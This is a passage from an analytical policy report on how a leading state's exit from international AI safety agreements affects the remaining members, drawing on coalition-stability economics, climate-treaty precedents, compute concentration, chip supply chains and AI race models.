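Heinkelmann-Wild's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists the project as a dissertation completed in 2024 and doesn't include the regression among the journal articles. An unpublished book manuscript based on the dissertation puts more weight on leadership by other Western governments and by the organisations' own staff. It adds detailed studies of the Iran deal, the World Trade Organization and two UN agencies, drawing on more than 60 interviews, which should help to show whether those leaders made the difference. *ExitUS Dataset*, a working paper by Heinkelmann-Wild, extends the list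 to more than 160 American exits up to 2024. It still finds that some institutions decay and others hold up, and that the system as a whole is resilient.

These past rates may be too optimistic for the late 2020s. Heinkelmann-Wild said in an LMU interview, *As US disengagement puts global institutions to the test, what's sustaining them* (2025), that European governments were doing less to fill the gap than in Trump's first term. Heinkelmann-Wild attributed this to the rise of right-wing populists, public distrust and weak economies after the pandemic, and Russia's war in Ukraine. The war has pushed up defence spending and made Europeans afraid of provoking the United States, on which they depend for protection.

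Some organisations have learned from earlier exits. The United States once paid more than 20 per cent of UNESCO's budget. When it rejoined under President Biden, UNESCO reduced that share to about 8 per cent, so the latest American withdrawal will do it much less harm. Heinkelmann-Wild thinks European governments could afford to support more institutions in this way, because the sums are small compared with their defence budgets, but that they are less willing to do so than before.

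## Whether the remaining members cut their own effort

When a leading state leaves an AI safety agreement, the other members may all stay but test fewer models or spend less on research, and the agreement can then achieve much less. They may instead do more to make up for the loss. Economists have worked out when to expect each reaction, mostly for environmental treaties, using a theory first developed to explain price-fixing cartels.

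### What holds a coalition together

The firms in a cartel agree to produce less so that the price rises. A firm outside the cartel gets the same high price and can sell as much as it likes, so it earns more than the members do. This gives members a reason to leave, but a firm that leaves also starts producing more, which lowers the price it gets. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) proved that an industry with a limited number of identical firms always has some size of cartel that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. If there are so many firms that one departure doesn't move the price, no cartel is stable.

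Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, apply the same test to treaties. Let *P*(*k*) be what each member gains when *k* states belong to a coalition, and *Q*(*k*) what each outsider gains. The coalition is stable if it meets two conditions:

- Internal stability: *P*(*k*) ≥ *Q*(*k* − 1), so no member gains by leaving.
- External stability: *Q*(*k*) ≥ *P*(*k* + 1), so no outsider gains by joining.

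A coalition is *profitable* if each member does at least as well as it would if nobody cooperated. A profitable coalition can still be unstable, because a member may do even better by leaving while the others keep cooperating.

### Ten equal states

Suppose ten equal states each put some effort into AI safety. Every unit of effort, whoever makes it, is worth 1 to each of the ten. A state's cost is half the square of its own effort, so each extra unit costs more than the last. A state acting alone stops when another unit would cost it more than 1, so it supplies one unit. Coalition members also count the benefits to one another, so a unit is worth *k* to a coalition of *k* states, and each member supplies *k* units.

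| Members | Effort per member | Total effort | Net gain per member | Net gain per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

A member of a coalition of four gains 14 but would gain 15.5 if it left and the other three stayed, so it leaves. A member of a coalition of three gains 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, so it has no reason to leave. In general, staying in a coalition of *k* members is at least as good as leaving only if (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0, so no coalition larger than three is stable.

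In a 1995 study for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, Scott Barrett worked through the same case in larger units. The stable coalition of three achieves only about 12 per cent of what the ten states could gain if they all cooperated. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) shows that the limit of three holds however large the benefits and costs are. Higher stakes make leaving more harmful, but they also make members contribute more, which makes staying more burdensome.

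If one of the three members leaves, total effort falls from 16 units to 12. The leaver cuts its effort from three units to one. Each of the two remaining members cuts its effort from three units to two, because it no longer counts the benefit to the leaver. Half of the loss comes from states that didn't leave. The split is the same in a coalition of any size *k* if the members are equal, because the leaver cuts *k* − 1 units and each of the *k* − 1 remaining members cuts one.

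In this model, the remaining members stop doing work that was worthwhile only because the departing state also benefited. They don't do this to punish it. For example, Japan might test an AI system for dangers that mainly threaten Canada, on the understanding that Canada will do the same for Japan. If Canada leaves, Japan may drop that test and keep the ones it needs for itself.

Many treaties have far more than three members, so the model is missing something. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached similarly pessimistic results when states interacted repeatedly and could punish one another. But Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that the number of states that can sustain full cooperation varies greatly with the problem. The limit may be fewer than three for one problem and at least 200 for another.

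Harstad describes one way a larger coalition can hold. If a member leaves and the others expect it back, they may sign only a short agreement so that they can soon negotiate a bigger one. States invest little during a short agreement, because a state that has invested can reduce its emissions cheaply, and the others will then press it to accept a tighter limit. The prospect of this slump in investment makes leaving less attractive. By the same reasoning, if a leading state does leave an AI agreement, members that hope for its return may put off building shared testing facilities whose benefits would take years to appear.

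### When the largest member leaves

A model with equal states is a poor guide to what happens when a leading state leaves. Suppose instead that a coalition has three members, and that each unit of effort is worth 6 to the largest member and 2 to each of the others. A unit is worth 10 to the coalition as a whole, so each member supplies 10 units, for a total of 30.

If the large state leaves, it considers only its own benefit and supplies six units. The two small states then consider only their combined benefit of 4, so they supply four units each. Total effort falls from 30 to 14.

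| Who leaves | Total effort | Cut by the leaver | Cut by those that stay | Leaver's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three equal states | 16 to 12 | 2 | 2 | 11.5 to 11.5 |
| The large state | 30 to 14 | 4 | 12 | 130 to 66 |
| One small state | 30 to 18 | 8 | 4 | 10 to 34 |

When the large state leaves, the other members' cuts in effort are three times as large as its own. The large state still has a lot at stake, so it keeps doing much of the work. The small states cut more because most of their effort was for the large state's benefit. When a small state leaves, most of the loss comes from that state's own cuts.

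Each small state gains 10 inside this coalition but would gain 18 if there were no agreement at all, so the small states would join only if the large state paid them. If it paid each of them 24, they would have no reason to leave, and it would still keep 82, more than the 66 it would get outside. A leading state's exit would end these payments as well as the shared effort. This is one reason to watch a state's funding when it stays in an AI network in name only.

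The large state's net gain falls from 130 to 66 if it leaves, while a small state that leaves more than triples its gain. Ordinary free-riding is therefore a weak explanation for a leading state's departure. Its government has more likely come to see the benefits of cooperation as smaller or the costs as larger. The American government's complaints about burdensome regulation fit this explanation better than they fit a plan to let Britain and Japan do its safety work.

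A large state's change of view can reduce effort even if the state stays, and this loss is easy to blame on the exit. Suppose a new government in the large state values a unit of effort at 1 instead of 6, which gives it a small state's reasons to leave. After it leaves, it supplies one unit and the other two members supply four each, for a total of nine. If the same government had stayed, the coalition would have counted its lower valuation and each member would have supplied five units, for a total of 15. The coalition originally supplied 30 units, so the change of view accounts for 15 of the 21 units lost and the exit for six.

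These examples rest on the strong assumption that members choose their effort to maximise their combined gains. Most AI commitments so far are too shallow for that, so the remaining members would have little to cut when another state leaves. The model applies better to a future agreement in which states make sacrifices for one another.

### When the others do more

In all these examples, a unit of effort is worth the same however much states are already doing. In practice, the first tests of a model may catch its worst flaws, and later tests may find less and less. If so, when a state leaves, more of the valuable work is left undone, and the remaining members have a reason to do it.

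Suppose three equal states form a coalition, and each values the next unit of effort at 12 minus the total so far. Each supplies 3.6 units, for a total of 10.8. If one leaves, it cuts its effort to 2 units, but the other two raise theirs to 4 each, so the total falls only to 10. The remaining members replace half of what the leaver withdrew. They stop counting the leaver's benefit, which lowers their effort, but the drop in total effort makes each further unit worth more to them, which raises their effort by more.

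Economists call efforts *strategic substitutes* when a cut by one state leads others to do more, and *strategic complements* when it leads them to do less. Whether AI safety efforts are substitutes or complements may matter most for how an exit affects the remaining members' efforts, and it probably differs by task.

### Accident prevention and shared research

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, questioned the habit of adding up everyone's contributions to a public good. For a *weakest-link* good, such as a sea wall that is no better than its lowest section, only the smallest contribution matters. Only the largest matters for a *best-shot* good, such as asteroid defence (AI Impacts, 2016), where one country that can deflect an asteroid protects everyone.

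How states react to one another depends on the type of public good. A sea wall is a weakest-link good, so raising your own section achieves nothing if a neighbour lets its section crumble. If the country with the best asteroid defence, a best-shot good, abandons it, you have a strong reason to build your own. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found in experiments that people free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot ones, as the theory predicts.

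Preventing AI accidents looks like a weakest-link good, because one careless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe. But other countries' precautions probably keep some value even after a leading state stops taking any, which would not be true of a strict weakest-link good. Suppose that two countries host frontier developers and that each has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. If the second country halves its risk, the chance that neither causes one rises from 81 to 85.5 per cent, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. If the first country has left an agreement and its risk has doubled to 20 per cent, halving the second country's risk still adds 4 points. The first country's risk would have to reach 50 per cent before the gain fell to 2.5 points.

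A government that thinks this through would therefore keep most of its precautions after another state leaves. It may still drop them for fear of falling behind in the AI race, but that depends on which countries are close to the frontier.

Shared safety research is closer to a best-shot good. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect that a model is hiding its aims, everyone can use it, and a second discovery of the same method adds little. When a leading state stops paying for such research, other governments should have more reason to pay for it, but they may not be able to replace the lost work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research probably gets too little money already, because it has high upfront costs and its benefits spill over to people who didn't pay. Some safety research also requires access to frontier models, which the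 remaining members may not have.

Rivals may keep sharing some kinds of research even after one leaves an agreement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares such sharing to that between Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information, and notes that some safety advances give little competitive edge. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests research on shared protocols and on ways to verify what other countries' AI developers are doing. But verification research is most useful when there are promises to verify, so a leading state's exit could reduce demand for it.

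Two institutes duplicate each other's work if they test the same model for the same flaw, but their efforts add up if they test for different flaws. If the American centre stopped testing for biological risks, Britain's institute would have a strong reason to do more of that testing, if developers allowed it.

### A model of leaving the Paris Agreement

Climate policy offers the best test of these ideas, because the United States has left the Paris agreement twice. *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement*, published in 2020 by Sælen, Hovi and colleagues, presents a computer model of the first exit. The model has 162 actors, counting the EU as one, and each makes a new emissions pledge every five years. A pledge depends partly on the actor's own ambition and partly on what others have promised and delivered.

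A *reciprocity* setting between 0 and 1 determines how strongly states respond to one another. At 0.5, a state that expects others to cut emissions by one percentage point less lowers its own cut by half a point. The researchers compared scenarios in which the United States stayed, was out for one presidential term, or was out for two. They assumed that a two-term absence would delay American cuts by ten years.

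When reciprocity was high and trust in the agreement's reviews was strong, most of the early increase in emissions was American. From about 2040, however, the exit raised other countries' emissions more than American ones, even though the United States had returned by then. When reciprocity was zero, other countries didn't react.

In a simplified version of the model, the size of the knock-on effect depends heavily on the reciprocity setting. Suppose the United States produces 15 per cent of world emissions and weakens its pledge by ten percentage points, which adds 1.5 per cent to world emissions. Other states, which fully trust one another's pledges, respond to this and then to one another's responses. If reciprocity is 0.5, they weaken their pledges by about 1.3 points each, which adds another 1.1 per cent. If it is 0.9, they weaken them by about 5.7 points each, which adds 4.9 per cent,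 more than three times the direct effect. The knock-on effect is larger than the direct one when reciprocity is above about 0.6.

Nobody has measured reciprocity between governments, so the researchers ran the model more than a million times with different settings. In the runs where states never weakened an existing pledge, 0.64 per cent of those with the United States in the agreement stayed within the emissions limit for 2°C of warming. The share was 0.33 per cent when the United States was out for one term and 0.12 per cent when it was out for two. Some settings are much more realistic than others, so these figures aren't probabilities.

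The researchers also ruled out negative reciprocity, so no state in the model could respond to the American exit by doing more. The model therefore shows how much damage follows if states copy one another, but it can't show whether they would make up for an exit.

Two political scientists interviewed for *Four more years of Donald Trump could ‘delay global emissions cuts’* (Gabbatiss, 2020), an article on the climate news site Carbon Brief, raised other doubts. Johannes Urpelainen questioned whether the Paris Agreement had ever changed American emissions or had just recorded what would have happened anyway. Sylvia Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen objected that governments respond at least as much to politics at home as to other governments. Urpelainen and Thijs Van de Graaf had already argued, in *United States non-cooperation and the Paris agreement*, that an American exit wouldn't undermine other countries'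 pledges, because domestic policy drives those pledges.

### What governments did after 2017 and 2025

Events after the first announcement mostly support Urpelainen and Van de Graaf. In July 2017, a month after President Trump said the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, the other G20 members declared the agreement irreversible. No other state withdrew. In September 2020, two months before the American exit took effect, China promised to become carbon neutral before 2060. The same month, the European Commission proposed raising the EU's 2030 target from a 40 per cent cut in emissions to 55 per cent, and EU governments accepted the proposal that December.

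Other governments also replaced some of the American money. In 2014, countries promised about $10.3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which supports poorer countries. The United States promised $3 billion of that. In 2019, without the United States, the others promised about $9.8 billion, roughly a third more than they had in 2014.

A few governments did less. President Erdoğan said in July 2017 that the American decision to leave the Paris Agreement made Turkey less likely to ratify it, and Turkey did not ratify until October 2021, after the United States had rejoined. Brazil submitted a pledge in December 2020 that allowed more emissions than its previous one, although President Bolsonaro was hostile to climate policy for his own reasons.

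The first exit was also unusually slow. Climate Strategies notes that the agreement's rules barred the United States from leaving until the day after a presidential election, so other governments could reasonably wait to see who won. They may have kept up their effort partly because they expected the United States to return.

The second exit was faster. The United States gave notice in January 2025 and left a year later. Again, no other state gave notice in 2025. Nearly all governments missed the February deadline for new pledges, but more than a hundred had submitted them by the end of the November climate summit. China promised to cut its emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. This was its first target for an absolute reduction, but it disappointed many analysts. EU governments struggled to agree on a figure for 2035 and settled on a range. This response looks less like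 compensation than the one in 2020 did. But defence spending, trade disputes and weak economies also explain it, and the falling cost of solar power and batteries was pushing governments to do more.

The record of the Paris Agreement suggests that when states choose their own pledges, their effort depends little on what other states do. This is reassuring for most current AI cooperation, which also lets governments decide how much to do. The record is weaker evidence about an agreement in which states accept limits in exchange for limits on others.

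### The Kyoto Protocol without the United States

The Kyoto Protocol was closer to such an exchange, because richer countries negotiated binding targets with one another. When President Bush rejected it in 2001, the other governments kept their targets but made them easier to meet.

One reason was the protocol's participation rule. To take effect, the protocol needed ratification by at least 55 countries, including enough richer countries to account for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent, so without it the protocol could not take effect unless Russia, with 17 per cent, ratified. At talks in Marrakesh that November, governments let Russia claim credit for up to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year absorbed by its managed forests, almost twice its earlier allowance. Japan and Canada had already won generous forest credits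 in Bonn in July. Russia ratified in 2004, and the protocol took effect the following February.

The American exit also weakened the market for emission permits. Russia and Ukraine had many spare permits because their industries had shrunk after 1990, and the protocol allowed them to sell these to other members. The United States would probably have been the biggest buyer. Without it, the spare permits could cover much more of the remaining buyers' needs, so those countries could meet their targets with smaller cuts of their own.

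*Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* cites a later judgment that Kyoto was "a largely ineffective treaty". The American exit was only partly responsible. Harstad notes that only 37 countries ever committed to reductions, and the protocol set no targets for China or India.

A similar loss would be hard to see in an AI agreement. Suppose a treaty required members to test every model above a certain size. If the United States left, the others might keep the rule but raise the size threshold, or accept developers' own tests as proof. Counting the remaining members and their meetings would not reveal either change.

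### Making it costly to leave

The economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that countries serious about climate change form a club. According to *Earth stewardship*, members would give one another trade benefits that non-members couldn't get. In his simulations, agreements without penalties achieved almost nothing, while even a small tariff on outsiders could produce a large and stable coalition.

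In the example of ten equal states, the penalty needed to keep members from leaving grows with the size of the coalition. A penalty of 1.5 is enough to hold four states together, and 4 is enough for five. Holding all ten together takes a penalty of 31.5, because a state that leaves benefits so much, for free, from the hard work of the other nine.

The Montreal Protocol barred members from buying CFCs, or products containing them, from non-members. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* explains that this stopped companies from moving to a country outside the treaty and selling back to members. A fund also compensated poorer members for the cost of complying.

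It is less clear that these trade measures were decisive. In *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a later chapter of the FAO study, Barrett cites a 1988 American government estimate that taking part would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits. Even if no other country had acted, the same cuts would have been worth $1,373 billion to the United States. A country with that much to gain needs no penalty to keep it in, so the trade measures probably mattered more for countries with less to gain.

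Penalties are hard to use against a leading state. Carraro and Siniscalco warn that economic threats may not be credible when they also hurt the countries that carry them out, and a European ban on American AI services would hurt European businesses immediately. *The effectiveness of climate clubs under Donald Trump* (Sprinz, Sælen and colleagues, 2017) simulated climate clubs and found that the absence of American leadership significantly limited the clubs. It made less difference whether the United States eventually followed the others or lagged behind.

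Carraro and Siniscalco also suggest linking the public good to something that members can keep for themselves, such as the results of joint research. An AI agreement can already keep test results and warnings from outsiders, and it could also offer members time on shared computers. Such benefits would be worth most to countries that lack them, so they would do more to keep Canada or South Korea in the agreement than to keep the United States in.

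Some treaties instead carry the threat of ending altogether if a member leaves. Under the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which Barrett describes, a member could respond to an unresolved violation by giving notice to terminate the whole agreement. The treaty would end nine months later, and all four countries would return to hunting without limits. A convention on North Pacific fisheries was set to end if any of its three members withdrew.

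In the example of ten equal states, such a rule would make full cooperation stable. A state that left would gain only 9.5, because the treaty would collapse, instead of the 81.5 it would gain if the others carried on. It would gain 50 by staying, so it would stay. But this works only if the others would actually give up. The remaining nine could gain 41.5 each by continuing and only 9.5 by giving up, so they would be strongly tempted to save the agreement. The threat is more believable in a small group, where one exit destroys most of the value of carrying on. An agreement on limits between the United States and China would collapse if either left, even without a written clause.

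A larger AI treaty could use a minimum-participation rule, so that no state has to accept limits until enough others have done so. The proposed middle-power treaty measures participation by world output and population, so it could take effect without including any frontier developer. A rule based on frontier AI development would protect members from restraining themselves while the main developers faced no limits. But it would also let any state with a large enough share block the treaty from taking effect, or demand concessions for joining, as Russia did over Kyoto.

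## How concentrated AI capability changes the effect of an exit

Only the United States and China host enough frontier development to block an AI treaty in this way, and the United States hosts most of it. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026), in 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters (large groups of linked chips), China had 15 per cent and the rest of the world had 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 of that year's 107 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13.

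### How far behind China is

American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Tests from 2026 show similar or smaller gaps. In April CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months. UK AISI, its British counterpart, found that the same two Chinese models were four to five months behind on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for similar models in 2025. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which Moonshot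 AI released in July, did much worse than the newest frontier models on such tasks.

The gap is therefore probably still between four and eight months. These tests compare released models, so they miss models that developers use only internally.

### Coverage with and without each state

Coverage is the share of frontier AI development in states bound by an agreement. It can be measured by computing power or by the number of notable models. For a treaty that caps development, a more useful measure is how long a developer outside the treaty would take to pass the level where the members stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably need a couple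 of years.

| States outside the agreement | Computing power covered | Notable 2025 models covered | Time before an outsider passes the members |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | No outsider |
| United States | 25% | 45% | None, since it already leads |
| China | 85% | 67% | About six months |
| United States and China | 10% | 12% | None |
| Everyone else | 90% | 88% | A couple of years |

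By every measure, an American exit does more damage than any other state's. The damage from a Chinese exit depends on the kind of agreement. A testing network without China would still reach 85 per cent of the computing power and could keep finding flaws in most of the leading models. A cap on development would lose most of its value, because the members would be holding back their own developers to gain a six-month delay. Such a cap is close to the weakest-link case, in which the least careful participant largely determines the result.

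If Britain or the EU left, coverage would fall by less than ten percentage points. Losing Britain could still hurt a testing network badly, because Britain's institute does much of the testing. The coverage figures don't measure that loss of expertise.

Heinkelmann-Wild's finding that institutions fare worse when the United States is essential to their task is consistent with this. It also suggests judging whether a state is essential by calculating coverage without it, before anyone knows whether the institution will survive.

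### Why computing power is an imperfect measure

The panel's figures do not distinguish between clusters used to answer customers' questions and clusters used to train new models. They also leave out clusters that nobody has publicly identified, which may include military ones.

A bigger problem is that developers differ in how much capability they get from their chips. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet a few months later, Z.AI's best model was only about six months behind. China's 15 per cent share of computing power therefore understates its share of capability.

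Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Most treaty proposals define the models they cover by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, or FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, and most proposals call for revising them as algorithms improve. If members failed to lower a threshold, the treaty would cover fewer models of a given capability, even if no state left.

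Chinese developers have also learned from American models through *distillation*, training one model on another's answers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, described in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation, but Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts don't think distillation alone explains China's progress.

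If distillation matters a lot, the six-month estimate for a lone American pause is probably too low. Chinese companies have stayed about six months behind American companies that kept releasing better models they could learn from. They might take longer to pass American companies that had paused, since they would have to find the next improvements themselves. By the same reasoning, an American exit that sped up American development would also speed up Chinese development, even if China stayed in the agreement and kept its promises on everything else.

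Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, run it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't see how people use it or withdraw it. Since January 2026, these models have been about four months behind the best closed models on average, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a closed American model becomes able to help an amateur break into a power company's computers. American officials can make its developer block such requests, but about four months later a person in any country may be able to download a model with the same ability.

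Exits by China and the United States would matter for different dangers. China may be the most important state for preventing misuse by criminals and terrorists, because the best open-weight models in 2026 have mostly come from Chinese companies. The United States is the most important for preventing people from losing control of a new and more capable system, because its companies have been the first to reach each new level of capability.

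National shares are also misleading when companies work across borders. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner. Chinese companies rent American chips in South-East Asian data centres, and the panel's figures would count those chips towards the host country's share because they go by location. A treaty has to specify whether a state is responsible for the data centres on its territory, the companies based there, or both. Covering both gives the remaining members some leverage over the companies of a state that leaves. If the United States left, Ireland could still inspect American companies' data centres in Ireland, although the companies could respond by moving their most sensitive work to the United States.

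### What the leaver does not control

No state, including the United States, makes frontier AI by itself. The UN panel lists three companies that each hold at least 80 per cent of the world market for one step in making AI chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, manufactures the most advanced chips. Nvidia, in the United States, designs AI chips. If the United States left an AI treaty, the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could in principle refuse to supply it.

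Taiwan and the Netherlands would be very unlikely to do so. Taiwan relies on American weapons and political support against China, and American companies are TSMC's biggest customers. ASML's machines contain American parts, which has helped the US government press the Dutch government to keep the most advanced ones out of China. Both governments have also moved closer to the United States on supply chains. Tanner and colleagues report that the Netherlands and the EU joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, in June 2026, and that Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement.

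A refusal would also work slowly, because it would limit only the new chips the United States could get. American companies would keep the chips they had, which already make up most of the world's large clusters.

The same supply chain gives the United States much more power over China. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences intended to stop Chinese companies using large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI had already missed its schedule for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and the new rule could delay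 the model into 2027.

These figures come from unnamed people at a time when Chinese companies had an interest in seeming either badly hurt or unaffected. Z.AI also released a smaller model that same week, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models with around three to four times as many parameters. But if the figures are roughly right, chip controls could slow a Chinese company's major releases by half or more without stopping them. That would make a Chinese exit less damaging to a treaty that the United States was still enforcing.

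China also has some leverage over the United States. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics, and the United States later eased some of its trade measures in a deal that restored supplies. China could restrict exports again if the United States left an agreement between them. The middle powers, which would have to maintain a treaty if both left, have no leverage that is as easy to use.

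### Market access and the delay to the AI Act

The middle powers' strongest asset is probably the EU's market of about 450 million people, since developers that sell there have to follow EU rules. The market gives the EU influence over a leading state's developers only if they expect the EU to enforce those rules.

Tanner and colleagues note that in 2026 the EU deferred the obligations for high-risk systems in its main AI law, the AI Act, by 16 months, while the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August. American pressure may have contributed to the delay, since the US government had attacked European technology rules for more than a year. The European Commission said that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, and European companies had also asked for a delay. We can't tell how much each of these mattered.

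The delay also doesn't support a strong conclusion about frontier AI, because the high-risk obligations mostly cover uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and education. The AI Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025 and are stricter for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A company deciding how to test its next frontier model would look mainly at those duties.

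Still, the delay is modest evidence against relying on the European market to replace a missing leader. It shows that the EU will postpone its own rules when they become costly or awkward at home. Restricting American AI to enforce a treaty would cost the EU far more than the high-risk rules would.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed using market access to enforce AI standards. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. It would certify whole jurisdictions and leave governments to supervise their own companies. Certified countries would ban imports from uncertified ones if the goods were made using AI. They could also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to those countries, and certification could require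 both measures.

Aviation already works somewhat like this. When the US aviation authority finds that a country's regulator falls short of international standards, that country's airlines can't start new services to the United States, which gives them a reason to press their government for better regulation. The proposal also draws on the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks elsewhere treat customers from those countries with more suspicion, which can push governments to change their laws.

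The system would probably work well against a small country that had no AI rules and invited careless developers to build data centres there. The country would need imported chips and foreign customers, and certified countries could deny it both.

A certification system enforced by trade bans would work much less well against the United States. If it were uncertified, members would have to ban American software, cloud services and any other American goods made with AI's help, which may soon mean nearly all of them. The export ban would have little force while Nvidia and most existing chips were on the American side. The aviation and banking systems work largely because the United States belongs to them and other countries want access to its airports and currency.

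China falls in between. With the United States, the EU and Japan all certified, China would have a lot to lose, but so would they, because they buy so many Chinese goods. They would probably limit the ban to a small share of trade, such as AI services and cars.

Certifying countries has another drawback when a leading state leaves. A careful American developer could meet every standard and still lose its foreign customers because Washington had left the oversight system. The developer might lobby Washington to rejoin, but if that failed, it would have less reason to keep following the standards. An organisation that expected such an exit might therefore let companies qualify on their own, as long as they accepted foreign inspectors.

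### Why a small lead is more dangerous than a large one

An exit can also change how careful developers are in a race. The best-known model of this is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

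When two teams know each other's capability and the leader has an advantage of Δ, the team behind can win only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Its payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with an expected *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* ≤ Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken.

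| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (Δ/*e*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

A leading state's exit could do harm by increasing enmity. In the table, doubling enmity from 0.25 to 0.5 triples the risk of disaster when the lead is small. A leader twice as far ahead can tolerate the extra enmity with no extra risk. By this reasoning, an American exit would be more dangerous when China is four months behind than when it is 14 months behind.

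In the model, the danger also rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can work out exactly how much safety it must give up to get ahead. Leaving a network that shares such information might therefore make a race safer, which is a problem for supporters of joint testing. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later found through modelling that the effect depends on the conditions of the race. The testing network also shares information about dangerous flaws. A team that learns a rival's model has such a flaw, and that its own may have it too, has a reason to be more careful whoever is ahead.

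### When a state gains by defecting first

The race model starts without an agreement. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask when two powers would keep an agreement they already have. Each can continue to cooperate or secretly break the rules. Once one side discovers that the other is cheating, it abandons the rules too, and the two race.

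Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth *W*, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If *d* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the first defector's chance of winning if it doesn't, the agreement is stable when *W*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1.

| Value of winning (*W*) | Chance of catastrophe (*d*) | Agreement is stable if the first defector's chance of winning is below |
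|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

Aarne and Petrie think the first row is reasonable and conclude that a good inspection system could keep an agreement stable, because it would catch a cheat before it got far ahead. The condition also implies that when winning is worth 1.5, no lead is large enough to tempt a state if the chance of catastrophe is above a third. (The paper gives the threshold as 1/*W*, or two-thirds, which looks like a slip, since the correct expression is 1 − 1/*W*.)

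The result is less likely to hold for a state that is already ahead. Suppose the United States thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race. With the values in the first row, racing is worth 1.08 to it, slightly more than the agreement, so it would leave or refuse to join. If it thought the chance of catastrophe was 20 per cent instead of 10, racing would be worth 0.96 and it would stay. A fairly small change in a leading government's estimate of AI risk can therefore determine whether it leaves. Aarne and Petrie add that the trailing state could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader.

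Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes the agreement look more stable than it would be. Most governments would much rather see their rival lead the world than see humanity go extinct. If defeat is worth 0.3, the limit in the first row falls from 74 to 68 per cent.

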